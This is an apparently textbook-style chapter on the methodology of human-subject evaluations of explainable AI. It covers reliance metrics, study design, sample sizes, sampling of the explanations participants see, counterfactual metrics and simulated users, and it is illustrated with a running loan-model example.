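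Even over-reliance can be misleading, because the officer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance, of which 20 asked people to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Suppose the original officer did this:

| First decision | AI's advice | Cases | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
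| Right | Right | 60 | 60 right |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 right, 4 wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 right, 6 wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 wrong |

She followed wrong advice from the AI in 14 cases. In 8 of them she had already made the same mistake, so the advice changed her mind for the worse in only 6.

Ten of the 22 studies therefore use measures that exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Relative AI reliance is the share of her errors that she corrected when the AI was right, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is the share of her correct decisions that she kept when the AI was wrong, here 6 of 12, or 50%. These measures show the advice's influence more clearly, but asking for a first decision may make people think harder than they would at work.

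Readers also need to check the formulas. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of correct first decisions that people changed to wrong ones, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. Under their formulas, the officer's over-reliance falls from 70% to 19% (6/32), and her under-reliance rises from 5% to 12.5% (4/32).

Other measures record only how much people move towards the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of them. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's, as a share of the initial gap. If a loan officer first puts the risk of default at 40%, the AI says 20% and she settles on 25%, she has moved 15 of the 20 points, so the weight of advice is 0.75. Like agreement, neither measure shows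 whether she was right to move.

### What does a good score prove?

A participant can predict a model's outputs without knowing its rule, just as a surrogate can match a model while using the wrong features. If high incomes and long job tenures always go together, someone who learned from the swapped table will still predict every score correctly. The researcher can detect her mistake only by including applicants who have one without the other. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark that replaces human predictions with automated ones, applies this idea by choosing test questions that differ systematically from the explained examples.

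People can also succeed by using prior knowledge. If a model is right 95% of the time, people who know the subject can predict most of its outputs by giving the correct answers. Lage and colleagues invented their aliens to prevent this, and Hase and Bansal made sure that half of the model's outputs were wrong.

Recent work suggests that the second precaution isn't always enough. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models as substitutes for human participants, again with a model that was wrong on half of the test inputs. On several datasets, the language models predicted over 70% of that model's outputs from just a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, without seeing any examples or explanations. Always giving the true answer would have scored 50%, so they must also have matched at least 40% of the model's errors,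 probably because the same texts were hard for both. People may also make some of the same mistakes as a model.

Adding explanations usually made little difference. One test used the professions dentist, physician and surgeon. One method described dentists with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the answer "dentist". The two methods scored the same.

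Poché and colleagues then replaced the answer names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the language models would have to learn from the explanations. The best explanation in this test revealed only that Class_0 meant "surgeon". It beat every real method of the same type but gave no information about how the model being explained worked, which is another case of leakage. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and using tasks that are hard to solve from prior knowledge. Their language models were fairly small and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

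A participant who has learned to predict the model may still not make better decisions with it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2020 that results on a prediction task did not carry over to actual decisions made with the AI's help.

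## How is a human-subject experiment on explanations designed?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a more faithful explanation of the loan model helps people predict its decisions. Few experiments have tested such a question. Only two of the 21 comparative studies reviewed in *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) varied the fidelity of the explanations. Baer and colleagues have since varied fidelity with a simulated AI that sorts curves into two classes, and the loan study below borrows much of their design.

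### What is the study supposed to show?

A researcher has to decide what she is claiming before she collects data. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, recommend defining everything the explanation is meant to affect and drawing a diagram of the expected causes and effects. In their own experiments, a system advised people on insulin doses. Rule-based explanations slightly improved people's understanding of the system but not their decisions. Both rule-based and example-based explanations seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. If the team had measured only how often people followed the advice, they could have mistaken this persuasion for a success.

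The plan for the loan study could look like this:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | People who study the correct attributions predict the bank's decisions better than people who study the swapped ones |
| Audience | Adults without training in machine learning |
| Task | Forward simulation with new applicants |
| Main outcome | Share of 20 test decisions predicted correctly |
| Smallest difference that matters | 10 percentage points, or 2 of the 20 decisions |

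The experimenter has to choose the value in the last row, because no formula gives it. Baer and colleagues also chose 10 points, but a bank that loses money on every misunderstanding might choose 5.

The loan model's three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight kinds of applicant, which participants could memorise. The researcher therefore adds five yes-or-no facts that the bank ignores, such as whether the applicant owns a car. This makes 256 different applications, and participants have to learn which facts matter. They know that the bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.5.

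Even the swapped attribution leads to a wrong prediction for only two of the eight original kinds of applicant, those whose only strength is a high income and those whose only strength is a long job tenure. If all eight kinds are equally common, someone who follows it perfectly will be right 75% of the time. The study can then find a difference in accuracy of at most 25 percentage points if everyone follows their table, and this maximum depends on which applicants the researcher shows.

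She should also check the fidelity of her explanations before anyone sees them, which is easy here because the formula is known. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) review 97 papers with user studies and say that most experiments skip a thorough check, so some may have measured only a placebo effect.

### What should the explanation be compared with?

A result means little without a comparison group, and different groups answer different questions:

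| The comparison group sees | A better result with the explanation suggests that |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The explanation is better than nothing |
| The AI's prediction alone | The explanation adds something to the prediction |
| A placebo, such as "The computer analysed your application" | The information in the explanation helps, not just having one |
| A rival explanation | This explanation is better than the rival |

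For decision tasks, the natural comparison group sees the AI's prediction without an explanation. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looked for defective electronic products. All the workers received the AI's score, and a randomly chosen group also received a heatmap explaining it. If the other workers had received no AI help, the researchers could have credited the explanation with a benefit that came from the score. In the loan study, which uses forward simulation, the group without explanations sees the bank's decisions only during training.

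Shymanski and colleagues expect almost any explanation to do better than none, so they consider a comparison with no explanation too easy. A placebo is a harder test. Rong and colleagues suggest random explanations as another baseline, but random bars would direct people to the wrong facts about an applicant, so a real explanation could do better just by not misleading them.

Comparing only rival methods has the opposite problem, because one of them will usually score highest even if none is useful. Baer and colleagues gave every group an explanation, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether their least accurate explanations were merely useless or misleading. The loan study therefore has three groups, who see the correct attributions, the swapped ones or none. The main test compares correct with swapped attributions, and comparing swapped attributions with none tests whether the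 swapped ones do harm.

### Should everyone see every explanation?

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one kind of explanation, while in a within-subjects design each participant sees all of them. Within-subjects designs need fewer people because the researcher compares each person's scores across explanations, so differences in ability between people don't affect the comparison. If people's scores with two kinds of explanation correlate at 0.5, a within-subjects design with 25 participants gives the same precision as a between-subjects design with two groups of 50.

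The loan study can't take advantage of this, because someone who has studied the correct attributions knows what the bank looks for and can ignore the swapped ones afterwards. The usual remedy for order effects is to have half the participants start with each table. This spreads practice and tiredness evenly, but those who start with the correct attributions can still remember the formula when they see the swapped ones.

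The design can also change the result. Rong and colleagues list a study of perceived fairness in which explanations had a significant effect within subjects but not between subjects. People probably notice differences more when they see several versions. A real loan applicant usually gets only one explanation, so the between-subjects result may better predict her reaction.

Slightly more than 55% of the papers in their review used between-subjects designs, about 30% used within-subjects designs, and about 15% combined the two. Within-subjects designs are popular when participants are scarce, as in two of the reviewed studies, one with 14 medical professionals and one with five radiologists. *CoAX* (2026), an experiment on how people use attributions, combined the two designs. Each participant saw only one type of explanation, to avoid learning effects, but took the test both with and without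 it.

### How many participants?

A small study can easily miss a real difference. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

n per group = 2σ²(z for alpha + z for power)² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of participants' scores and δ is the difference to detect. Alpha is the accepted risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and power is the chance of detecting one that does. For a one-tailed alpha of 0.05, z is 1.645, and for 80% power it is 0.842.

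The researcher has to guess σ in advance. Baer and colleagues assumed that scores would be spread evenly between 35% and 95%, which gives σ = 0.60/√12 = 0.173. With 50 people per group, the detectable difference is

δ = 0.173 × √(2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 50) = 0.086

or 8.6 percentage points. That is slightly better than the loan study needs. A difference of 10 points would take about 37 people per group, while 5 points would take about 148, because halving the difference quadruples the sample.

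One-tailed tests need fewer people because they can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test, which could also show that the correct attributions made people perform worse, would need about 64 people per group to detect a difference of 8.6 points.

The guess for σ can be wrong. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.237 in the group with fully correct explanations and 0.179 in the group with the next most accurate ones. With those figures, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more between the two groups. A pilot study gives a better guess. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) based its sample size on pilot data and had 85 people in each of its three main conditions.

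Most researchers don't report a power analysis. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) examined 220 papers with user studies. Of the 126 that were purely quantitative, 111 reported no power analysis. Only 26 of the 220 papers gave any reason for their sample size, and those tended to have larger samples.

### Recruiting and testing people

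Participants should resemble the people the claim is about. Rong and colleagues give the example of computer science students, who are a poor choice for testing explanations meant for bank customers because they may already know how such explanations work. But real users' knowledge can also be a problem. Van der Waa and colleagues asked healthy people to imagine having diabetes, because patients' experience with insulin could have affected the results. This avoided that problem but leaves open whether patients would respond the same way.

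The loan study recruits lay people online, so it can't support conclusions about loan officers. Researchers often ignore such limits. Peters and Carman found that 68% of the papers they reviewed drew at least one conclusion that was about people or users in general, or was otherwise unrestricted.

A session could follow the procedure of Baer and colleagues:

1. Participants give consent, read the instructions and answer questions that check whether they understood the task. Anyone who fails twice leaves.
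2. The software assigns the rest to a group at random.
3. In 20 training trials, participants predict a decision and then learn what the AI decided.
4. In 20 test trials, they predict without feedback.
5. They describe the rule they think the AI follows, and rate the explanations.

For the loan study, the researcher must make one change and remove the attributions during the test, because they would reveal the score. Baer and colleagues kept their explanations visible during the test, but those showed which part of a curve mattered, not the curve's class.

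The comprehension check comes before random assignment because the swapped attributions might confuse some people, and removing those people afterwards would hide the effect the researcher wants to measure. Strict checks also limit whom the results describe. *CoAX* kept 335 participants and excluded 165 for failing its comprehension questions, so its results describe the two thirds of people who understood the instructions.

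Participants who understand the task may still not put in effort. Attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, catch some careless participants. Researchers can also ask participants at the end whether they answered at random. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), nine of 128 participants admitted to this or to using outside help, and the main results stayed significant without them.

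Baer and colleagues paid participants £3.00 for an estimated 20 minutes. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), a laboratory study, offered €10 per hour or course credit. An ethics board normally reviews the plan before recruitment. In the loan study, it would have to consider that one group gets false explanations, and it might ask the researcher to tell those participants afterwards.

The last step before collecting data is preregistration. The researcher publishes a dated record of her hypothesis, main outcome, sample size, exclusion rules and planned analysis. Readers can then see whether she chose the outcome in advance or picked the most favorable one after seeing the results. Exploratory work is still legitimate if she labels it as such. Vasconcelos and colleagues, for instance, say that their third study was exploratory and had no preregistered hypotheses.

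### Analysing repeated answers

The 100 people in the main comparison give 2,000 answers, but each person's answers are related, because someone who has worked out the formula will get nearly everything right. If one person's answers correlate at 0.1 on average, the 2,000 answers carry about as much information as 690 independent ones.

The simplest solution is to give each person one score, her share of correct answers, and compare the group averages. Baer and colleagues did this. A mixed model keeps the individual answers and accounts for both the person and the applicant:

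log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the attributions are correct, 0 if swapped) + u + v

Here β₁ is the effect of the correct attributions, u is how good this participant is at the task, and v is how easy this applicant is to predict. The model treats participants and applicants as samples from larger populations.

Researchers often forget that the test applicants are a sample too. Suppose all 20 belonged to the six kinds for which the two tables lead to the same prediction. Even a million participants who followed their tables perfectly would then show no difference. A result from 20 applicants applies to other applicants only if those 20 are typical, and recruiting more participants doesn't make them typical. The researcher can give different participants different applicants and let β₁ vary by applicant.

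In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 693 participants judged whether texts from a set of 678 came from a person or an AI. The statistical model included terms for each participant, each text and the trial number, because people may improve or get tired. Another term allowed the effect of the explanations to differ between human and AI texts. In a pilot, some explanations had seemed to push people towards answering "human", which raises accuracy on human texts but lowers it on AI texts.

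The effect of an explanation can also differ between people. Participants in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* rated their understanding of charts with and without a written explanation. Ratings rose for 55.5% of them, stayed the same for 18.8% and fell for 25.8%. The average gain alone would not show that some participants' ratings fell.

Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. If the researcher also tests trust, satisfaction, confidence and response time, she has five outcomes. If these are independent and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests, so each result would need p < 0.01. Naming one main outcome in advance largely avoids the problem. Baer and colleagues made five planned comparisons without a correction, arguing that each answered a separate question.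 That is debatable, but their significant results would also have passed the stricter threshold.

### When the difference is not significant

Suppose people with the swapped attributions score 5 points lower, and the difference is not significant. The study may have been too small to detect a real effect, so this result doesn't show that fidelity is irrelevant.

A non-inferiority test asks whether the researcher can rule out a loss as large as the smallest one that matters, here 10 points. She can read both tests from a 90% confidence interval for the loss. If the whole interval is above 0, the loss is significant. If the whole interval is below 10, she can rule out a loss of 10 points or more. With σ = 0.173, this gives the four outcomes that Baer and colleagues distinguish:

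| Estimated loss | People per group | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 50 | 6.3 to 17.7 | Meaningful reduction |
| 5 points | 100 | 1.0 to 9.0 | Small but detectable reduction |
| 1 point | 50 | −4.7 to 6.7 | No meaningful difference |
| 5 points | 50 | −0.7 to 10.7 | Inconclusive |

The same observed loss of 5 points is inconclusive with 50 people per group, but with 100 it is both real and too small to matter. The label "meaningful reduction" overstates the result in the top row, since the true loss could still be below 10 points.

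If there is truly no difference, 50 people per group give an 89% chance of ruling out a 10-point loss. The researcher has to fix this 10-point margin in advance, because otherwise she could choose one to fit her result.

The literature contains many non-significant results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for example, found no evidence that explanations improved any form of reliance compared with the AI's advice alone, in line with several earlier studies. Such findings make a large benefit less likely, but a non-significant result can't by itself rule out a small one.

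### How good are the studies in practice?

In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analyse 607 papers with user studies. They report that most of the studies lack a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations, are hard to reproduce, and are far removed from real users and applications. In the blog post *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins says that fewer than 10% of the hundreds of experimental papers she read had openly available data. This is an impression, not a systematic count, but it also suggests that many studies are hard to reproduce.

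Stumpf and colleagues report similar complaints from participants at the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, who said that many explanation methods are never tested with people and that researchers who do run such tests lack consistent measures. Two studies of "understanding" may therefore have measured different things. In response, the participants sketched designs that others could reuse. In one, nurses decide which patient should get an available intensive-care bed, see the AI's ranking, and decide again. The ranking comes with an explanation except in the control group. The designs include less detail on how to recruit enough nurses or hiring managers, which is often the hardest part.

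Replications are rare, but Nava Tintarev told the seminar about a series of them on systems that make recommendations to groups, such as a restaurant for several friends. One experiment tested whether more detailed explanations changed how people rated the recommendations for fairness, consensus and satisfaction. To the researchers' surprise, the level of detail made no difference, and the ratings depended mainly on how the system combined the group members' preferences. Tintarev warned that such replications need careful thought about the baseline, the choice of a within-subjects or between-subjects design, and the difficulty of the task. The participant's role needs the same care, since someone who imagines being in the group may judge a recommendation differently from an outsider.

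## How can metrics choose what participants see?

Researchers can score every explanation with functional metrics before a study and use the scores to choose which ones participants see. They have to choose because a participant can judge perhaps 20 or 30 explanations before getting tired, while the model may have thousands of outputs to explain. Researchers who choose by hand may pick instances that suit their hypothesis, and if they draw a few at random, the result can depend on which instances happen to be drawn.

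### How much can the draw matter?

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ran the same comparison with two kinds of draw. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its answer. For some participants, the software greyed out highlighted words that people were likely to consider irrelevant. The four groups had about 40 people each.

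Two groups saw one fixed set of 20 reviews, and greying out words did not significantly change their accuracy. In the other two groups, each participant saw their own random set, and greying out words raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%. In an earlier experiment with the fixed set, participants' mistakes had clustered on just two of the 20 reviews, which may explain the difference.

Lai and colleagues attribute the missing effect to the fixed set. They are probably right, but they analysed the two draws separately and did not test whether the effects differed, so part of the difference may be due to chance. The choice of reviews mattered less for self-reports, as perceived understanding rose with both draws.

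Figures from Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, show how large a part luck can play. They asked 87 people to predict how a classifier had labelled 89 photographs, and about half of the participants also saw saliency maps. On average, the maps raised the share of correct predictions by 8 percentage points. But the standard deviation across photographs was 17 points, and on 33 of the 89 photographs the maps made predictions worse. For a random draw of 10 such photographs, the standard error from the draw alone would be about

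17 / √10 = 5.4 percentage points

so 95% of draws would give an average change between roughly −3 and +19 points. Some of the 17 points is noise from the participants, which makes this range a little too wide. Recruiting more people would remove that noise, but only more photographs would reduce the rest.

### Six ways to choose

Suppose the bank has replaced its formula with a neural network, and an explanation method has produced an attribution for each of 1,000 past applicants. The researcher computes a fidelity score for every attribution. She can then choose instances in several ways, depending on her question:

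| Strategy | Procedure | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Remove attributions below a fidelity threshold and draw at random from the rest | Do explanations that pass the check help people? |
| Sampling across levels | Sort by fidelity, cut the list into bands and draw equally from each | Do people do better as fidelity rises? |
| Matched contrast | Pair each high-fidelity attribution with a low-fidelity one that is otherwise similar | Does fidelity itself make the difference? |
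| Disagreement | Draw applicants for whom two methods or two metrics give conflicting results | Which of the two is the better guide? |
| Diverse set | Group similar instances and draw from every group | Does the result hold across the model's range of behaviour? |
| Realistic errors | Keep the share of wrong outputs at the model's true error rate | How well will people do in actual use? |

She can combine some of these, for example by sampling across fidelity levels while keeping the error rate realistic.

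Sampling across fidelity levels ensures that the study includes enough poor explanations, which may be rare in a random draw. But low-fidelity attributions may also be longer than the others, or belong to applicants the network classifies with low confidence, and either difference could make prediction harder for participants.

A matched contrast deals with this problem by pairing each high-fidelity attribution with a low-fidelity one that has the same length, output and correctness, and similar model confidence. Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues used matched subsets in an experiment on trust. Matching can only balance measured properties, and dropping attributions that have no match may leave an unusual set of applicants. Where possible, it is cleaner to compare two explanations of the same applicant, as the loan study does with its correct and swapped attributions.

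Choosing cases where two explanation methods disagree reduces the number of trials needed to compare them. If both methods name the same features for an applicant, participants will probably make the same prediction with either, so researchers learn little about which method is better. But results from the chosen cases exaggerate the overall difference between the methods. If the methods disagree on 10% of applicants and one is 20 percentage points better on those, its advantage across all applicants is only 2 points.

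To choose a diverse set of instances, researchers can use clustering or an algorithm that adds one instance at a time. Lai and colleagues used SP-LIME, which does the latter, to choose 10 reviews in which participants marked the relevant words. At each step, SP-LIME picks the review that adds the most important words not yet covered. Important words are those with a large influence on the model across the whole dataset, so a few reviews can cover much of what the model usually relies on.

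Fidelity isn't always the right score for choosing which explanations participants see. Liao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* that the importance of each criterion depends on what people use the explanation for. An engineer looking for a fault in a model needs faithful explanations, while a lay person making a decision may accept a less faithful one if it is shorter. For a study of lay decision-making, it may make more sense to sample explanations of different lengths.

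### How many of the outputs should be wrong?

Many experiments show participants a far higher share of errors than the model makes in use. The AI in the film-review study was right 85.2% of the time, but half of the outputs that participants saw were wrong. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the classifier had mislabelled 59 of the 89 photographs. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) used 36 images of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, and the model was wrong on half of them. The study covered only six digits, all of which the model often confused.

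A realistic sample of 20 film reviews would contain about three model errors, too few to measure over-reliance well, so there is good reason to include more. But the average result can then mislead readers who take it as a forecast of real use, because explanations often have different effects on right and wrong outputs.

The film-review results show how much this matters. The first two rows below follow from the accuracy and over-reliance that Lai and colleagues report for the random draws, and the last row recombines them using the AI's true error rate:

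| Reviews | Original highlights | Some words greyed out | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 93.6% | 95.1% | 1.5 |
| AI wrong | 55.6% | 68.5% | 12.9 |
| Half wrong, as in the study | 74.6% | 81.8% | 7.2 |
| 14.8% wrong, as in the AI's test set | 88.0% | 91.2% | 3.2 |

The benefit remains but is less than half as large. The change is greater for the saliency maps, which improved predictions by about 14 points when the classifier was wrong and made them about 3 points worse when it was right. With a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the average gain would fall from 8 points to 0.4. The 3-point loss is uncertain, so the actual average could be somewhat higher or lower.

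Ford and Keane found that the choice of examples helped participants only when the model was wrong. Their 98 participants couldn't read Kannada, so they judged each output by comparing the image with three examples of the digit the model had named. One group saw the examples most similar to the image. The other saw examples that were typical of the digit in the regions most important to the model. On a five-point scale of how correct the output seemed, the second group rated wrong outputs 2.49 and the first rated them 2.83. Both groups rated correct outputs nearly the same, at 4.33 and 4.35.

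Recombining the results assumes that people treat each output the same way however often the model fails, but someone who sees an error on every second trial may become suspicious. To forecast performance in use, it is safer to keep the error rate realistic and run more trials.

### Correcting for uneven sampling

The same kind of correction works for fidelity. Suppose the bank's 1,000 attributions fall into three bands, and the researcher shows ten from each:

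| Fidelity | Attributions in the band | Shown | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 200 | 10 | 0.65 |
| Low | 100 | 10 | 0.50 |

The plain mean of the three accuracies is 0.65. This would be the right forecast for a bank whose explanations were split equally between the bands, but 70% of this bank's explanations have high fidelity. The weighted mean multiplies each accuracy by the band's share of the whole:

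0.7 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.74

Put another way, each high-fidelity attribution in the study stands for 70 in the bank's files, while each low-fidelity one stands for only 10.

Equal sampling is better for comparing bands, but it estimates overall performance less precisely than proportional sampling. Suppose accuracy varies between the applicants in each band with a standard deviation of 0.2. With equal sampling, the weighted mean has a standard error of about 0.046 from the draw of applicants. Showing 21, 6 and 3 attributions, in proportion to the bands, would have reduced this to 0.037. But it would have raised the standard error of the difference between the high and low bands from 0.089 to 0.123, because the sample would have included only three of the 100 low-fidelity attributions.

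### Do counterfactual metrics predict people's ratings?

The fullest example of choosing instances by metric comes from Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They wanted to know whether the metrics that researchers use to compare counterfactual explanations agree with human judgement. In these definitions, the "changed input" is the altered version of the original that produces a different output:

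| Metric | Definition | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features changed | Lower |
| Proximity | Total size of the changes | Lower |
| Closeness | Average distance from the changed input to its five nearest training examples | Lower |
| Diversity | Average of (1 − normalised mutual information) over all pairs of changed features | Higher |
| Oracle score | Model's probability for the new output × a second model's probability for it | Higher |
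| Trust score | Distance to the nearest examples of any other class / distance to the nearest examples of the new class | Higher |
| Completeness | Importance of the changed features that are among the model's top five / importance of all five | Higher |

Normalised mutual information is close to 1 when one feature nearly determines the other, so diversity is high when the changed features are unrelated. The trust score, which is calculated without human participants, is high when the changed input looks like a typical member of its new class.

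In the original loan model, an applicant with no debts, a low income and a short job tenure scores 0.3, and the bank rejects her. One counterfactual gives her a high income, and another gives her a long job tenure. Either change alone would get her approved. Each counterfactual changes one input from 0 to 1, so both have a sparsity and a proximity of 1. If the weights are used to measure importance, completeness is 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

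Liedeker and colleagues generated counterfactuals for three models, which classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, people by obesity level, and patients by whether they had heart disease. The method found valid counterfactuals, meaning ones that changed the model's output, for 991 test cases. Because valid counterfactuals are true of the model, the study tests qualities other than fidelity.

To choose among them, the researchers computed the seven metrics for each explanation and grouped explanations with similar scores by k-means clustering. They then drew at random from each cluster in proportion to its size, taking at least one from every cluster. The final 85 explanations came from the three datasets very unevenly:

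| Dataset | Valid counterfactuals | Shown | Share shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 755 | 30 | 4% |
| Obesity | 211 | 30 | 14% |
| Heart disease | 25 | 25 | 100% |

The heart disease dataset accounts for 2.5% of the valid explanations but 29% of those that participants saw. This hardly affects the average rating, because the three datasets got similar ratings. Weighting by the number of valid counterfactuals changes the average only from 2.10 to 2.07.

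The analysis covers 167 people, who each rated 12 explanations, and each explanation had about 24 raters. They answered five questions on a four-point scale: whether the model's output was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers were closely related (Cronbach's alpha = 0.88), and the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

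Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). This correlation would remain significant after correcting for testing seven metrics, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in quality scores. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value.

The correlations differ widely between the datasets, which is not visible in the overall figures. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had negative correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with several of the ratings. In the obesity dataset, diversity, the trust score and completeness had positive correlations of 0.37 to 0.52, and in the heart disease dataset no correlations were significant. A metric that correlates positively in one dataset and negatively in another can show almost no correlation in the combined data.

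Even the direction of these results is unclear. On the questionnaire, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", so lower numbers meant better ratings. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is correct only if they reversed the scale first, and they do not say that they did. The average of 1.87 for understandability appears to use the original scale, since on a reversed one it would mean that people found the explanations hard to understand. If the correlations also used the original scale, explanations with higher trust scores got worse ratings.

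The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from every combination of the seven metrics, using five kinds of statistical model. Most predictions were worse than guessing the average rating. In the case they present as typical, satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best combination accounted for 33% of the variation in ratings and the average combination for 7%. Using more than three or four metrics made the predictions worse. The poor predictions are weak evidence that the metrics lack useful information, because each model was trained on at most 24 explanations.

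The small number of explanations also limits what the correlations can show. Within one dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.5 or larger. With all 85 explanations together, that threshold falls to about 0.3. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a metric would need a strong correlation to replace human ratings, and the study could have detected one. Their results count against using any of these metrics as a general substitute for ratings, but a modest relationship within each dataset remains possible. To detect a correlation of 0.3 in every dataset, a new study would need about 85 explanations from each. Adding raters would help less, because it would only make each explanation's rating more precise.

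Sampling in proportion to cluster size preserved the natural mix of explanations, most of which presumably had middling scores. Sampling equal numbers with low, middling and high scores on a metric would have made a relationship easier to detect, but the correlation would have been larger than for ordinary explanations and would have needed weighting.

### Choosing examples that teach

Metrics can also select the examples that make up an explanation. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) used metrics this way to explain objectives that a language model picks up in training, such as giving longer answers. Each example is a prompt with the model's responses to it at successive stages of training, so a reader can see the behaviour change.

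Their algorithm scores a set of examples by fidelity and diversity. Fidelity here means how closely an example follows the overall trend. If u is the example's score on the objective at each stage and f is the trend,

fidelity = exp(−sum over stages of (u − f)²)

which is 1 for a perfect match. For diversity, the algorithm groups the prompts into eight clusters by topic and adds up the square roots of the numbers chosen from each. The first example from a cluster adds 1, but the second adds only √2 − 1 = 0.41.

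The algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the example that most increases the average of the two totals. Suppose one candidate has a fidelity of 0.9 but comes from a cluster that already has an example, while another has a fidelity of 0.5 and comes from a new cluster. The first would increase the average by (0.9 + 0.41)/2 = 0.66 and the second by (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, so the algorithm takes the second. This procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible average.

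To test the selection, the researchers showed 20 people four examples at a time and asked them to choose the model's objective from four options. Half of the 400 judgments used examples chosen by the algorithm and half used random ones. Participants were right 39.9% of the time with the chosen examples and 25.5% with the random ones; guessing would give 25%. The 95% intervals, which extend about 6 points either way, do not overlap.

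People therefore learned essentially nothing from the random examples. A researcher who had used only those might have concluded that lay people can't recognise such objectives. People did better with the chosen examples but were still wrong 60% of the time. This may be partly because a language model wrote the incorrect options after reading the same examples, so some of those options may have described the examples fairly well.

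The statistical test treated the 400 judgments from 20 people as independent, so the result looks more certain than it is. The study also had no condition with fidelity or diversity alone, so it can't show which of the two helped.

### Simulated users

A researcher with ten explanation methods can rarely afford to test them all on people. She can first try them on simulated users, which are programs that do the participants' task. In 2022, Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed such a procedure, called SimEvals:

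1. Choose the task and generate many questions with known answers, each containing the information that a participant would see.
2. Train a machine-learning model to answer them, separately for each explanation method.
3. Test it on new questions, and take the methods with the highest accuracy into the human study.

They compared the simulated users with people on three tasks: forward simulation, saying whether the model's output would rise if a given feature increased, and detecting a fault in the model's training data. A GAM, or generalised additive model, adds up a separate effect for each feature, as the loan formula does.

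| Task | Information given | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Effect of an increase | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
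| | Model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The large gaps between simulated users also appeared in people. LIME was far ahead on the second task for both simulated and human users, and SHAP and GAM were ahead on the third. The simulated scores greatly overestimated human accuracy, and Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn that small differences between simulated users may not appear in people.

Forward simulation provides the weakest support. The human figures come from Hase and Bansal, whose participants made their predictions without explanations in view, whereas the simulated users had the explanation of each test input. The simulated users' scores may therefore partly reflect leakage.

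A low simulated score is usually more informative than a high one. If a program trained on many examples can't find the answer in an explanation, people probably won't find it there either, unless they have relevant knowledge that the program lacks. A high score means only that the information is present, perhaps in a form that people wouldn't notice.

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tried to make the simulated user behave more like a person. Their simulated user is a decision tree that makes at most two checks in a row and rounds numbers to one significant figure. One version, meant to represent people under time pressure, uses only the two largest contributions in an attribution. The procedure, XAIsim2real, compares properties of explanations instead of named methods, so a result might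 apply to methods that nobody has tested yet.

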